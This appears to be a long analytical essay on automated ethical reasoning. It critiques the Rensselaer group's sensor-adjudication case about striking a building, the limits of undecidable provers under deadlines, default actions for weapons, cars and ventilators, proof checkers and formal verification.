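In the version Bringsjord and colleagues published in 2021, a NATO squad has intelligence that terrorists are using an old hospital to prepare an attack on civilians. Civilians may also be inside, so the squad needs to know whether it may destroy the building. Its adjudicator applies the doctrine of double effect, but the designers settle every clause in advance except the one about net benefit. For instance, they assume that blowing up a structure is not generally forbidden in itself.

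To test the remaining clause, the adjudicator asks whether this formula is true:

∃p (Inside(p, building) ∧ PlanningAttack(p)) ∧ ∀p (Inside(p, building) → ¬Civilian(p))

In English, the clause means that somebody inside the building is planning an attack and nobody inside is a civilian. If there are no attackers, destroying the building has a utility of zero and the clause fails.

This is much cruder than summing good and bad effects, as the group's 2017 work did. A single civilian outweighs any attack the strike could prevent, however many people the attack would kill. Philosophers usually turn to the doctrine of double effect because it sometimes permits an act that will foreseeably kill bystanders, but this version never permits one. A cautious squad might prefer this, but the case doesn't test weighing lives against lives.

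Four reports reach the adjudicator one after another.

| Ruling | What the sensor reported | The sensor's view of the clause, according to the adjudicator |
|---|---|---|
| t₁ | A high-altitude drone detects nobody in the building. | The clause fails, because there are no attackers. |
| t₂ | A low-altitude drone scans someone in a doorway, and a bug makes it report a person who is both inside and not inside. | The drone withholds judgement. |
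| t₃ | A soldier's wall-penetrating radar detects two people near a desk who seem to be assembling a weapon. | The clause holds. |
| t₄ | The squad patches the low drone, which looks through a window and finds that the men are civilians and the "weapon" is a car engine. | The clause fails, because there are civilians. |

The second row depends on information from outside the logic. In this calculus, a drone that believes a contradiction believes everything, so it can't be withholding judgement. The adjudicator sensibly concludes that a broken sensor counts as withholding judgement, but it does so using background information that somebody had to think of beforehand.

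### Do the levels add up?

The adjudicator then grades its own belief that the clause fails. The 2021 paper has four strength levels:

1. At least one other agent believes the claim.
2. Level 1 holds, and it is more reasonable to believe the claim than to withhold judgement.
3. Level 2 holds, and it is more reasonable to believe the claim than to believe its negation.
4. Every agent believes the claim.

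A claim reaches level 2 of reasonableness when more agents believe it than abstain, and level 3 when believers also outnumber opponents. The last column below shows the level based on the agents that have reported so far.

| Ruling | Clause fails | Withholds | Clause holds | Published level | Level by counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| t₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| t₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
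| t₄ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Only the last two of the four levels match. At t₁, one agent has reported and it believes the claim, so every agent does if only those that have reported count. The published level of 3 makes sense if "every agent" also includes those that haven't reported. But they have no opinion yet, so they should then count as withholding, and two agents withholding against one believing would reduce the level to 1.

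The 2 at t₂ is harder to explain. One believer and one abstainer tie, so believing isn't more reasonable than withholding, and the claim should stay at level 1. If a tie were enough, the claim would pass level 2 but also level 3, because no agent yet believes the clause holds. The claim can stop at exactly level 2 only if someone opposes it.

The mistakes don't affect the final verdict. At t₄ the adjudicator believes at level 3 that the clause fails, so the squad may not destroy the building. But the approach's main attraction is that a machine can check every step, and such a check would have caught the incorrect 2.

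A machine may not have computed the adjudication. Bringsjord and colleagues list four runs of ShadowProver, one for each report, which took 3.52, 3.82, 2.88 and 2.87 seconds. In each run, the program works out what a single sensor believes. None of the runs compares the sensors with one another, which the program must do to adjudicate. The group implemented only part of the reasoning and left out the ethical substrate. It also "took liberties" with perception by assuming that the sensors could recognise a civilian or a weapon.

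### The vote from the empty building

At t₄, reports from two sensors count against the strike, but for incompatible reasons. The repaired drone has detected civilians, while the high drone still reports that the building is empty.

By then the adjudicator has two reports of people inside, so it has good grounds to think that the high drone is wrong. It could even identify the faulty premise. The high drone detected nobody and concluded that nobody was there, on the assumption that a state-of-the-art scanner like itself would have found them. The reports from the radar and the repaired drone both undermine that assumption. The high drone still keeps its vote in the 2021 case, whereas in Dung's framework either report would attack its argument, which would fall unless something defended it.

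The civilians in this story survived partly because a drone failed to notice them. Without its vote, one sensor would report that the clause fails and one that it holds. With no abstentions to outnumber, both claims would reach level 2 and neither would reach level 3, so the squad would have no ruling. If it then brought up a second radar that also mistook the engine for a weapon, the adjudicator would believe at level 3 that the clause held.

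The high drone's vote would be less troubling if the adjudicator gave it less weight than a direct sighting. The group's definition leaves some room for this because it compares numbers only when "everything else" is equal. But it gives no way to tell when everything else is unequal, and in the published case the count alone decides the outcome.

### A grid world with a dust cloud

*Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* uses the same building and similar sensors in a second version of the case. People of interest are working on an unknown device in an area with a history of terrorist training, and the adjudicator must tell humans whether there is a threat. It doesn't have to decide whether to destroy anything or apply the doctrine of double effect, so this version tests how the system handles poor perception, not ethical reasoning.

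The simulation models perception in more detail. The agents move through Minigrid, a simulated world made of square tiles. Walls block cameras but not radar, and an opening in one wall represents the garage where the men are working. Special tiles stand for the men, the device and clouds of dust. Each sensor runs on ARCADIA, a program that models human attention. On every cycle, ARCADIA's components propose items, such as a moving object or a new command, and the program selects one as the focus of attention. The components then use that item to generate more. A sensor reports an object only after attending to it long enough to build a full representation, so a distraction during that time can make the sensor miss something in plain view.

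The reports go to ShadowAdjudicator, the group's reasoner for uncertain arguments. ShadowProver handles strict deduction, whereas ShadowAdjudicator can let a stronger argument defeat a weaker one as new information arrives. In the same paper, the group compares it to the judge in a debate between a proponent and an opponent, except that any number of agents may submit arguments. It grades beliefs on a scale of eleven values:

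| Value | Meaning | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Certain | −5 | Certainly not |
| 4 | Evident | −4 | Evidently not |
| 3 | Beyond reasonable doubt | −3 | Beyond reasonable belief |
| 2 | Likely | −2 | Unlikely |
| 1 | More likely than not | −1 | More unlikely than not |
| 0 | Counterbalanced | | |

The numbers don't mean what they did in 2021, when a 3 could mean that two sensors disagreed with one. Here the group reserves 5 for mathematics and gives perception a 4, because anyone's perception can be mistaken. This improves on the older calculus, in which an agent knew whatever it perceived.

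In the first of four stages, the high drone flies past and detects only the building, so the adjudicator's belief in a threat stays at 0. The low drone then approaches the garage and focuses on the men and the device, but a dust cloud blocks its camera before it can identify them, and the belief remains at 0. Next, the radar detects two men around a suspicious device, and the belief rises to 1, "more likely than not". Finally, the dust clears, the low drone's camera recognises a car engine, and the adjudicator concludes that a threat is "unlikely". Every run in the paper's three case studies took three seconds or less on an Apple laptop.

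The high drone behaves much better than it did in 2021. Under a new rule, an agent that perceives neither a threat nor the absence of one has a belief of 0, so failing to see anybody no longer counts as evidence that nobody is there.

### Half for the camera

The adjudicator arrives at these values with a rule that somebody wrote for this scenario. Each sensor's belief in a claim is multiplied by a weight, and the adjudicator adopts the largest result:

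adjudicator's belief = max(¼ × high drone, ¼ × radar, ½ × low drone)

When only the radar has perceived a threat, its belief is 4 and the other two are 0. The adjudicator's belief is therefore max(0, 1, 0) = 1, as published.

In the last stage, the radar's belief in the threat still has strength 4, while the low drone's disbelief has strength −4. The rule gives max(0, 1, −2) = 1 for "there is a threat" and max(0, −1, 2) = 2 for "there is no threat". So the adjudicator can derive both that a threat is more likely than not and that its absence is likely. It reaches the published verdict only if the stronger conclusion defeats the weaker, which is how the group intends its strength values to work.

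The outcome depends on the weights. If the radar had a weight of ½ and the camera ¼, the same reports would make a threat likely. With equal weights, the two sides would tie. The 2021 head count would also produce a tie, because one sensor reports a threat, one reports no threat and one reports neither.

The group justifies the weights by saying that some sensors perceive better than others. That is plausible, since a camera with a clear view of an engine is probably more reliable than a radar outline seen through a wall. But the 2024 paper gives no measurements to show that the camera should get twice the weight. The group also wrote the story used to test the rule, in which the camera's reading is correct. If the men had hidden a bomb under the bonnet of a car, the same rule would have led to the conclusion that a threat was unlikely.

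The arithmetic is also odd. The group insists that the eleven values are separate ranks, not points on a continuous range like probabilities, yet the rule multiplies them by fractions. The results stay on the scale because perception always has a value of 4. A radar report with a value of 3 would give the adjudicator a belief of ¾, which isn't one of the eleven values. The rule also gives no weight to agreement between sensors, whereas the 2021 method gave it too much. Even if all three sensors perceived a threat, the adjudicator's belief would be max(1, 1, 2) = 2, the same as if only the camera had. Three independent sightings could therefore never establish a threat beyond reasonable doubt.

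The published premises also contain a mistake. In them, the radar perceives the absence of a threat, and the adjudicator supposedly derives from this that a threat is more likely than not. The surrounding text makes clear that the radar was meant to perceive a threat. With the premise as published, the rule gives −1 instead of 1. A proof checker would have rejected the step, but it could not have determined whether the radar should have reported a threat.

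### Two arguments about a game show

In both versions of the building case, the sensors send claims and the adjudicator combines them by counting or weighting, making little use of the reasons behind them. Another case study in the 2024 paper comes closer to adjudicating arguments, although nobody's life depends on it.

The case is the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the other doors to show that it isn't there, then lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times out of three, because it wins whenever the first choice was wrong, though most people think it makes no difference.

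ShadowAdjudicator considers one argument for switching doors and one for staying. The argument for switching counts the wins across the three possible locations of the prize. Every step has a justification, but the argument relies on the agent's perception of the game, so its conclusion gets a value of 4. The argument for staying depends on the claim that the two remaining doors are equally likely to hide the prize. Its supporters usually give no reason for that claim. The best available justification is that many people say it, which can support a value of at most 1 in the calculus. The adjudicator therefore recommends switching.

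Here the program rejects a popular claim because of a weak step that a reader can find and dispute. The claim would have won under the 2021 head count, since most people wrongly believe it. A similar check would have helped in the hospital case, where the adjudicator needed to detect that the high drone's report of an empty building had no good support.

The group has also tried its reasoning on a physical robot, PERI.2, which solves a puzzle by placing coloured shapes on a board according to visual clues. In one example, a clue allows four positions for a blue square. Pieces already occupy three of them, so the robot proves that the square belongs in the fourth and puts it there. When artificial fog hid three of the clues, the robot couldn't find a proof and didn't solve the puzzle.

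A robot that can't see should behave this way. But fog only removes information, while the radar in the hospital gave a false report with high confidence, which is more dangerous. Each paper describes one scripted sequence of events. To learn how well an adjudicator handles false reports, the group would have to run the building case many times, with different sensors failing in different ways, and count the wrong verdicts.

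### Three judges at the hospital

Counting votes has a deeper problem than faulty sensors. The earlier vote on withdrawing a patient's treatment led to a paradox that theorists call the discursive dilemma. Changing just one detail of the 2021 building case would produce the same paradox.

In the published case, the high drone and the repaired drone report that there are no attackers, while the high drone and the radar report that there are no civilians. The radar and the repaired drone report that somebody is inside. If the adjudicator had counted votes on each question separately, it would have assigned belief level 3 to the conclusion that the building contained people who were neither attackers nor civilians. It avoids this strange result by counting only the votes on the clause as a whole.

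Now suppose the repaired drone detects a real weapon and a civilian through the window. We can treat the three sensors as judges who must decide whether the building is a military target and whether it is free of civilians. The clause holds only if both answers are yes.

| | Military target? | No civilians? | Does the clause hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High drone | No | Yes | No |
| Radar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
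| Repaired low drone | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The squad must leave the building alone if it votes on the conclusion, but it may destroy the building if it votes on the premises and then applies logic.

The 2021 definitions don't determine which procedure to use. Each of the three majorities is two to one with no abstainers, so each reaches level 3. Under the weakest-link rule, which the group's fuller calculus also uses, the two majority premises give level 3 support to the claim that the clause holds. The direct vote gives the same level of support to the claim that it fails. The adjudicator would have equally strong grounds for believing that the strike was acceptable and that it wasn't.

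The adjudicator in the published case only counts believers, although Bringsjord and colleagues say that it escapes such results by comparing arguments, including in this scenario. An adjudicator that examined the arguments could discard the high drone's, which would remove the dilemma and leave one sensor that has seen a civilian and another that hasn't.

### Is the adjudicator a dictator?

The group also has to answer an older and more famous result. Suppose three officers rank three options:

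| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer 1 | Strike | Wait | Withdraw |
| Officer 2 | Wait | Withdraw | Strike |
| Officer 3 | Withdraw | Strike | Wait |

Two of the three would rather strike than wait, two would rather wait than withdraw, and two would rather withdraw than strike. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so they don't yield a best option.

Kenneth Arrow proved that a cleverer voting rule can't fully remove the problem. He considered rules that turn every possible combination of individual rankings of at least three options into a consistent group ranking. If such a rule ranks X above Y whenever every member does, and its ranking of X and Y depends only on how the members rank those two, then one member is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

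According to its web page, the chief goal of *Surmounting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, a project at Rensselaer's RAIR Lab, is a theory that would let engineers build an AI system that works with humans to get past the theorem. The theorem holds whenever its conditions are met, so the 2021 paper looks for a condition to relax.

One assumption that could be dropped is that voters submit only rankings, since the group's sensors are also meant to send reasons. Dropping it is a legitimate way to avoid the problem, provided that the adjudicator uses those reasons.

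The other candidate is the ban on dictators. Bringsjord and colleagues concede that their adjudicator is in effect a dictator, though a "benevolent" one. They rely on a definition of a dictator as an agent whose favourite option necessarily wins, whatever others think of it.

This concession goes too far and concerns the wrong part of the system. Arrow's dictator is one of the voters. The adjudicator isn't a voter, because it has no opinion about the building until the reports come in. It is the rule that combines the votes, and the output of any rule trivially "wins". The system has a dictator in Arrow's sense only if one of the reporting agents always gets its way.

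In the building case, no sensor is a dictator under the 2021 head count, but the low drone comes close to being one under the 2024 rule. Whenever its camera has a clear view, its report counts for 2, and neither of the other sensors can count for more than 1. The camera prevails even if both of the others contradict it.

This makes the verdicts consistent. If the 2024 weights were applied to the three judges above, the squad would adopt all the repaired drone's answers: the building is a military target, it contains a civilian, and the clause fails. These answers are consistent because they come from one source. Whether relying on that source is wise depends on how often the camera is wrong when the other two are right. Engineers can measure this, but calling the adjudicator benevolent doesn't help them do so.

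Adjudicators can also disagree when they weigh arguments instead of counting votes. In *Judgement aggregation in multi-agent argumentation*, Awad, Booth and colleagues (2015) study how to combine the judgements of reasonable judges who look at the same conflicting arguments but differ about which to accept, reject or leave undecided. Bringsjord and colleagues object that this work, like Dung's, ignores what is inside the arguments, but looking inside them doesn't guarantee agreement. Two adjudicators could inspect every step of the radar's argument and still disagree about the strike, because one team of engineers gave the camera half the weight and another gave it a quarter.

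## What must the automated reasoner guarantee, and what if it finds no proof in time?

The adjudicator in the building case could compare the sensors' reports only after an automated reasoner had worked out what followed from each one. If the reasoner makes a mistake or runs out of time, a better rule for comparing arguments won't help. An engineer might want four guarantees from it:

1. **Soundness:** when it returns a proof, the conclusion really follows, so true premises never lead to a false conclusion.
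2. **Completeness:** when a conclusion follows from the premises, it eventually finds a proof.
3. **Termination:** it always stops.
4. **Timeliness:** it stops before the decision is due.

A reasoner can meet some of these guarantees without meeting the others. For example, a program that answers "no proof found" to every question is sound and very fast, but useless.

### Why a search may never end

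First-order logic allows the first two guarantees. A proof is a finite string of symbols, so a program could write out every possible string, starting with the shortest, and check each one. If a proof exists, the program will eventually find it. Real provers search much more efficiently, but the guarantee depends on the same idea.

If no proof exists, the search through the strings never ends. If the reasoner has found no proof after an hour, nobody can tell whether it will find one in the next minute or never. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no better method removes this problem. Turing showed that first-order formulae can describe any computer program so that "this program halts" follows from the description exactly when the program halts. A reasoner that always stopped with the right answer could therefore determine which programs halt, and Turing had already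 proved that no program can do that.

Second-order logic, which also generalises over properties, loses completeness as well. It can express axioms that only the natural numbers satisfy, so every truth of arithmetic follows from those axioms. A complete reasoner could therefore list all those truths, but Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no program can.

All this assumes that a conclusion "follows" if it is true in every model of the premises. The Rensselaer group rejects models, and Bringsjord and colleagues call it "nonsensical" to describe a cognitive calculus as sound or complete in the usual sense. If only the inference rules determine what follows, and a machine can check every use of them, a program can again find every proof eventually by listing strings and checking each one. But this method is complete only because conclusions that the rules can't derive no longer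 count as consequences.

*On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) left to future work the proof that the group's program, ShadowProver, follows its own rules and finds the proofs they allow. In the paper's sketch, ShadowProver alternates between a first-order prover and special rules for attitudes and duties until it finds a proof, and it returns "fail" when the special rules yield nothing new.

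The sketch depends on the first-order prover returning "fail" whenever no proof exists, but no first-order prover can always do this. On a hard question, the first call might run forever, and the program would never try the rule about beliefs that could have answered the question. A working version therefore needs a time limit on each call. "Fail" then means only that the prover found nothing in, say, one second, and the program has to retry the call later with a longer limit or it will miss some proofs.

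### The stopwatch

In *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception*, the group handles undecidability by aiming for success on particular cases. It borrows Herbert Simon's idea of "satisficing", or settling for a good enough solution. The system stops the reasoner if it has found nothing when its allotted processing time runs out. In the three case studies, no run came close to the limit.

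This is a fair reply to the claim that undecidability makes the project impossible. Church and Turing showed that no program can handle every case, but a hospital doesn't need one that does. However, the designers chose these cases, so the run times show that some questions are easy, but not how often a hard one will come up. Engineers would want times from thousands of cases and would look first at the slowest.

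Even a few seconds can be too long. The four runs in the 2021 building case took between 2.87 and 3.82 seconds each. The car in Tempe was travelling at about 20 metres a second when its radar detected Elaine Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. A reasoner that needed 3.82 seconds would have left 1.8 seconds, or about 35 metres. A car at that speed needs nearly 30 metres to stop, even with hard braking on a dry road. Running all four in sequence would have taken 13 seconds. The runs concerned a building, not a road, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale.

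A time limit can change the verdict. In the gun simulations, the program took less than a second to prove that the attacker ought not to fire and three seconds to prove that the rescuer was permitted to. With a two-second limit, the rescuer's gun would have stayed locked, but on a laptop twice as fast it would have fired, from the same premises and moral principles.

### Shorter proofs, longer searches

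Computer scientists usually assume that a more expressive logic makes reasoning slower. The Rensselaer group doubts that this applies to its work, citing Gödel's speed-up theorem.

According to the theorem, for any computable function f(n), such as 2ⁿ, however fast it grows, some theorems of arithmetic have a second-order proof of length n but no first-order proof as short as f(n). The same holds between second-order and third-order logic, and between each higher order and the next. The philosopher George Boolos gave an example in 1987. His conclusion follows from its premises in first-order logic, but a first-order proof would need more symbols than the observable universe could hold, while a second-order proof takes about a page.

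The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not that a question about a ventilator is one of them. The group acknowledges that Gödel's results directly concern only number theory, but thinks they carry over to other subjects.

A short proof can also be harder to find than a long one. Suppose a first-order prover has 10 options at each step and the proof takes 20 steps. An exhaustive search would cover up to 10²⁰ sequences. Now suppose a second-order proof takes only 10 steps, but each step has 1,000 options because the prover can also introduce new properties. The search would then cover up to 10³⁰ sequences, ten billion times as many.

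Good provers avoid most of those sequences. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Christoph Benzmüller and others (2023) reported that higher-order provers found a short proof of Boolos's example after people supplied suitable definitions. That supports the group's optimism, although the definitions came from someone who knew what a short proof would look like. The group claims only that engineers "just might" find enormous gains in particular cases. That possibility justifies experimenting with richer logics, but a commander still has no reason to expect an answer by a deadline.

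### The case for a logic that always finishes

Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015), in *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, translated the 2006 hospital example into a description logic, a limited language for categories and relations in which a program can always reach an answer. To confirm that code O*, which forbids both ending the life support and delaying the pain medication, guarantees the best outcome, they added the claim that something other than the best outcome is permitted. This produced a contradiction, so O* does guarantee the best outcome. One prover took 2.548 seconds to find the contradiction and another took 2.596.

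These times are close to ShadowProver's, and the method is guaranteed to stop. But Furbach and colleagues use standard deontic logic, which has the gentle murder problem and cannot express what a robot believes or intends.

The Rensselaer group argues that even everyday reasoning needs a more expressive logic. In its example, David knows that a dog with any scary property is scary, and that having prominent muscles is a scary property. He perceives that Rover has prominent muscles, so Rover is scary. The group formalises this in third-order logic, and ShadowProver finds the argument. But a designer could treat properties as ordinary objects and write "Rover has muscularity" and "muscularity is scary". First-order logic can then handle everything except the operators for knowing and perceiving, and with a finite list of dogs and properties, a program could always determine whether the conclusion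 follows. Arguments about what people intend make a stronger case for expressive logics.

Answer set programming avoids endless searches by replacing each general rule with all its instances. In the usual form of the method, the number of instances is finite, so the program always stops. It may still be slow, because in a hospital with 100 patients, a rule that relates three patients has a million instances.

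Lyon and van Berkel also had to prevent endless searches in their logic of choices and duties. A search can keep generating the same situation, so their procedure checks for such loops and stops when it finds one. This guarantees that every search ends, but it may still take a long time.

LogiKEy uses higher-order logic, which is undecidable, but Benzmüller and colleagues point out that this logic contains decidable parts, and that decidable questions from a simpler logic can remain decidable after translation into it. The provers pass such questions to specialised programs. Designers can therefore use one expressive framework for everything, provided that they work out beforehand which questions are certain to get an answer and set life-or-death deadlines only for those questions.

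### When refraining also kills

If the reasoner might not find a proof in time, someone has to choose a default action. The reasoner should search separately for a proof that the act is permitted and a proof that it is forbidden, which gives four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Should the weapon fire? | Should the car keep its speed towards an unknown object? | Should patient B get the only ventilator? |
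|---|---|---|---|
| Only permission proved | It may | It may | B may have it |
| Only prohibition proved | No | No, brake | No, consider patient A |
| Neither proved | No, ask a human | No, slow down and keep reasoning | Follow an allocation rule agreed beforehand |
| Both proved | No, report the contradiction | No, slow down and use a simple backup rule | Follow the same rule and report the contradiction |

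When the reasoner finds no proof in time, a weapon should usually hold fire, because nobody can undo an explosion and the squad outside the hospital can wait for another drone. There are exceptions, such as the case of the rescuer whose gun wouldn't fire.

A moving car has no neutral option, because keeping its speed is also a choice. Slowing down gives the reasoner more time, and a car that has halved its speed hits with a quarter of the energy. But braking hard for every possible obstacle would cause rear-end collisions, and Uber's engineers suppressed sudden braking because of false alarms. A sensible default would depend on the distance to the object and the traffic behind.

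The ventilator is the hardest case. In the earlier example, giving it to patient A led to 0.7 expected survivors, and giving it to patient B led to 0.9. If it goes unused because the reasoner found no proof, the expected number falls to 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, the sum of the patients' chances of surviving without it. Refusing to act without a proof is therefore the worst of the three policies here.

The robots in the 2006 hospital had to pause and consult humans when they reached no verdict. That works if a doctor answers quickly. Otherwise, the hospital needs a fallback rule, such as a clinical score or a lottery. Its ethics board should choose the rule before the emergency, because the rule will sometimes determine who lives.

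"Neither proved" can also have two causes. If a counter-model shows that the principles imply neither conclusion about the act, more computing won't help, and people need to add a principle or decide for themselves. If the search timed out, a longer one might succeed.

Designers should be especially careful with rules that draw conclusions from a missing proof. Answer set programming includes such rules by design. For example, if a program cannot derive that anyone authorised ending life support, it treats the authorisation as absent. This is reasonable when the search is certain to finish and the records are complete. But suppose a weapon may fire unless the reasoner proves that firing is forbidden, and the reasoner has a time limit. On a slower computer, the reasoner would prove fewer prohibitions in time, so the weapon would fire more often.

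### Arkin's governor

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor for autonomous weapons has an explicit default. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype that sits between the weapon and the software that plans an attack. Each of its constraints is expressed in propositional or deontic logic.

In the design by Arkin and colleagues, the weapon may attack only if no constraint forbids the attack and at least one requires it. If neither kind of constraint applies, the weapon holds fire. When the governor intervenes, it notifies the planning software, which can look for another way to continue the mission, and warns the operator about the constraint that the attack might have violated.

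The first condition is easier to satisfy by mistake than the second, which is met only when the governor finds a constraint that requires the attack. A governor that fails to recognise a civilian finds no violation, so the weapon fires if the rules of engagement also require the attack. A stricter default would require positive evidence that there are no civilians, though a weapon with that rule might almost never fire in a city.

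Arkin's team demonstrated the governor, but Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he didn't know whether the US Defense Department would use it.

### Checking that the premises can all be true

Preventing the case in the last row of the table matters more than choosing a default for it. Since everything follows from a contradiction, a reasoner with inconsistent premises can produce a valid proof that any strike is permitted. If it stops after the first proof it finds, nobody will notice that the opposite was provable too.

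Suppose a hospital merges two ethical codes from the 2006 example. Code J obliges the first robot to end a patient's life support, and O* forbids it. The test that Furbach and colleagues used would return yes when checking whether the merged code guaranteed the best outcome, and also when checking the worst, because adding any claim to a contradictory code leaves it contradictory. Furbach and colleagues therefore list consistency checking as a separate task for their prover, and in practice it has to come first.

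In a decidable logic, a program can always determine whether the premises are consistent. In first-order logic, a prover will eventually find any contradiction that exists, but if it finds none, it may have stopped too early. A model finder can help by constructing a situation in which all the premises are true. People can also inspect that situation for signs that the premises are wrong. For example, if the only situation that satisfies a hospital's rules contains no patients, the rules are consistent but probably wrong.

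The Rensselaer group's own logic has this difficulty. A rule in its fuller calculus lets an agent draw a conclusion from several uncertain beliefs, provided the beliefs don't together prove a contradiction. No program can always confirm this in first-order logic, so a machine can't check every use of the rule, although it must under the group's fifth requirement.

Engineers can check the moral principles for contradictions months in advance, with as much computing time as they like. Sensor reports arrive while the system is running and may contradict the principles or one another, so the system has to check for contradictions again in limited time.

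### One program searches, another checks

A prover has to be fast, so its programmers add many shortcuts, and each one may contain a bug. In the 1970s, Robin Milner's team got around this problem by having a small checker verify every step of a proof before the system accepts the conclusion. People then need to trust only the checker, not the large program that searches for the proof. In HOL Light, a proof assistant used in mathematics and engineering, the trusted part is about 400 lines of code.

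Dominik Winterer, Chengyu Zhang and Zhendong Su spent a year testing Z3 and CVC4, two leading solvers that determine whether a set of formulae can be true together. In *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutation for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020), they reported that developers had confirmed 819 separate bugs. Of these, 184 were soundness bugs, which make a solver give a wrong answer. Most formulae don't trigger such bugs, but engineers can't know in advance which ones will. LogiKEy's provers use solvers of this kind, but its proof assistant, Isabelle, can rebuild the proofs they suggest inside its own trusted core.

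Checkers have bugs too. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau et al., 2020) estimated that people had found about one critical bug a year in the proof assistant Coq, whose core is much larger than HOL Light's. Running two checkers written by different teams would reduce this risk, because a bad step would get through only if both accepted it.

A checker protects against false proofs but can't help when the search program misses a proof, so it makes the system sound without making it complete. Designers can therefore require a checked proof before the more dangerous act. If a weapon can fire unless the system proves that firing is prohibited, a search bug that misses the proof lets it fire. Requiring a proof of permission instead means that the same bug keeps it from firing. In the ventilator case, there may be no safer act to fall back on.

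### Could a language model do the searching?

If a checker verifies every proof, the program that searches for proofs can be a language model that often makes mistakes. Language models have quickly become better at finding proofs. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a machine can check. People had translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have nine hours. In 2025, Harmonic's Aristotle produced machine-checked proofs for five of that year's six problems. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and Aristotle together produced a Lean proof that settled an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

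This is strong evidence that models can find difficult proofs, and probably also the much shorter ones that a hospital would need. It is weaker evidence that they would be reliable in life-and-death arguments, because mathematicians usually agree on the axioms and have an exact statement to prove. Even with the Erdős problem, other mathematicians first had to reconstruct what he had meant to ask. In a hospital, the whole dispute may be whether "he shook his head" counts as refusing treatment, which Lean can't settle.

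If a model that searches for proofs can add premises, it can assume that the patient consented and then prove conclusions that the original premises don't support. The system must therefore fix the premises and the question before the search starts, and the checker must reject any proof that uses other premises or answers a different question. A three-day search would be far too slow for most emergencies.

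### Proving things about the aircraft before it flies

A designer can avoid the time limit by doing the hard reasoning before the system goes into service. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues did this in *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016) for software that controls an unmanned aircraft and chooses between plans when every plan breaks some ethical rule. An ethical policy ranks the violations, for instance by treating harm to people as worse than damage to property. They verified that the software always chooses the available plan it believes is most ethical.

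The engineers used model checking, in which a program explores every state that the software can reach, looking for one that violates the required property. In flight, the aircraft only compares plans, which is quick. It doesn't have to prove anything then, because the engineers already know that it will compare them correctly.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) applied the method to a robot that tries to keep a human from falling into a hole. The robot predicts the result of each possible action. The researchers proved that it selects an action it predicts will leave the human in the hole only if it predicts the same result for all its other actions. The robot could still let someone fall because its prediction was wrong, and the phrase "to the best of its beliefs" limits the guarantee for the aircraft in the same way.

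According to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), verifying four properties of the aircraft took four days, and model checkers could not keep up with a changing situation in real time. Four days is acceptable before a first flight, but it is a serious burden if engineers update the software every week or the system learns new ethical principles while it operates, because the old result may no longer apply. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) lists learning among the main difficulties for verification and describes formally verifying a whole complex system as unrealistic. Engineers can still verify the small part that makes the final choice, and test the cameras and predictions it relies on.

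## Where do the facts and the moral principles in a proof come from?

In the intensive care unit, sensors and records supply the facts, and people have to translate the hospital's rules into formulae and choose the moral principles. Even if the reasoner has been verified, a mistake in the facts, the translation or the principles can lead to a valid proof that a patient should lose his treatment.

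### Missing facts and false ones

The Rensselaer robot PERI.2 solved a commercial puzzle called Meta-Forms in clear air but failed to solve it in fog. The player places nine pieces on a board of nine squares, and the robot turns each picture clue into a formula. According to *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception*, the fog left the robot with "or" statements that it couldn't narrow down to a single position.

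If the camera had misread a clue instead, the robot could have proved that a piece belonged in the wrong place. The clues in this game are always consistent with a complete solution, so the robot could have detected a misreading if it derived a contradiction. But nobody guarantees that reports about a street are consistent, and a single false report may contradict nothing.

A sensor can also be very accurate and still usually be wrong when it raises an alarm. Suppose 2 per cent of the people in a town carry a weapon, and a detector gives the right answer for 95 per cent of armed people and 95 per cent of unarmed people. If it scans a thousand people, the expected results are:

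| | Detector reports "armed" | Detector reports "unarmed" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Unarmed | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 68 people reported as armed, about 28 per cent, are actually armed. Nearly all armed people are correctly reported, but there are so many more unarmed people that the 5 per cent of them wrongly reported as armed are the larger group.

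The logic can hide this problem. If a designer recorded the detector's output as a perception, the Rensselaer group's newer calculus would grade "this man is armed" as "evident" even though it was false 72 per cent of the time.

A better design would first calculate the probability that the person is armed, adjusting for how many people carry weapons in that place. Where half the people are armed, the same report is right 95 per cent of the time. A second report of "armed" would raise the probability from 28 per cent to about 88 per cent, if the two detectors' errors are independent.

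### The aircraft over the Gulf

On 3 July 1988, the captain of the USS *Vincennes* had to decide whether an approaching aircraft was an airliner or an Iranian F-14 about to attack. His ship shot it down. It was an airliner, and all 290 people on board died.

*Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (Huntsman, 2025) used this case to test whether a language model could judge which statements fit together. Huntsman had ChatGPT 4 rate pairs of statements, based largely on the official report, from 0 (inconsistent) to 10 (consistent), and compared its ratings with those earlier researchers had assigned by hand. One pair combined "the aircraft intended to attack" with the fact that it wasn't answering warnings on the distress frequencies. The model's response included the possibility that a technical failure or a misunderstanding explained the silence. By Huntsman's own assessment,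 the model's rating was better in each of the four largest disagreements.

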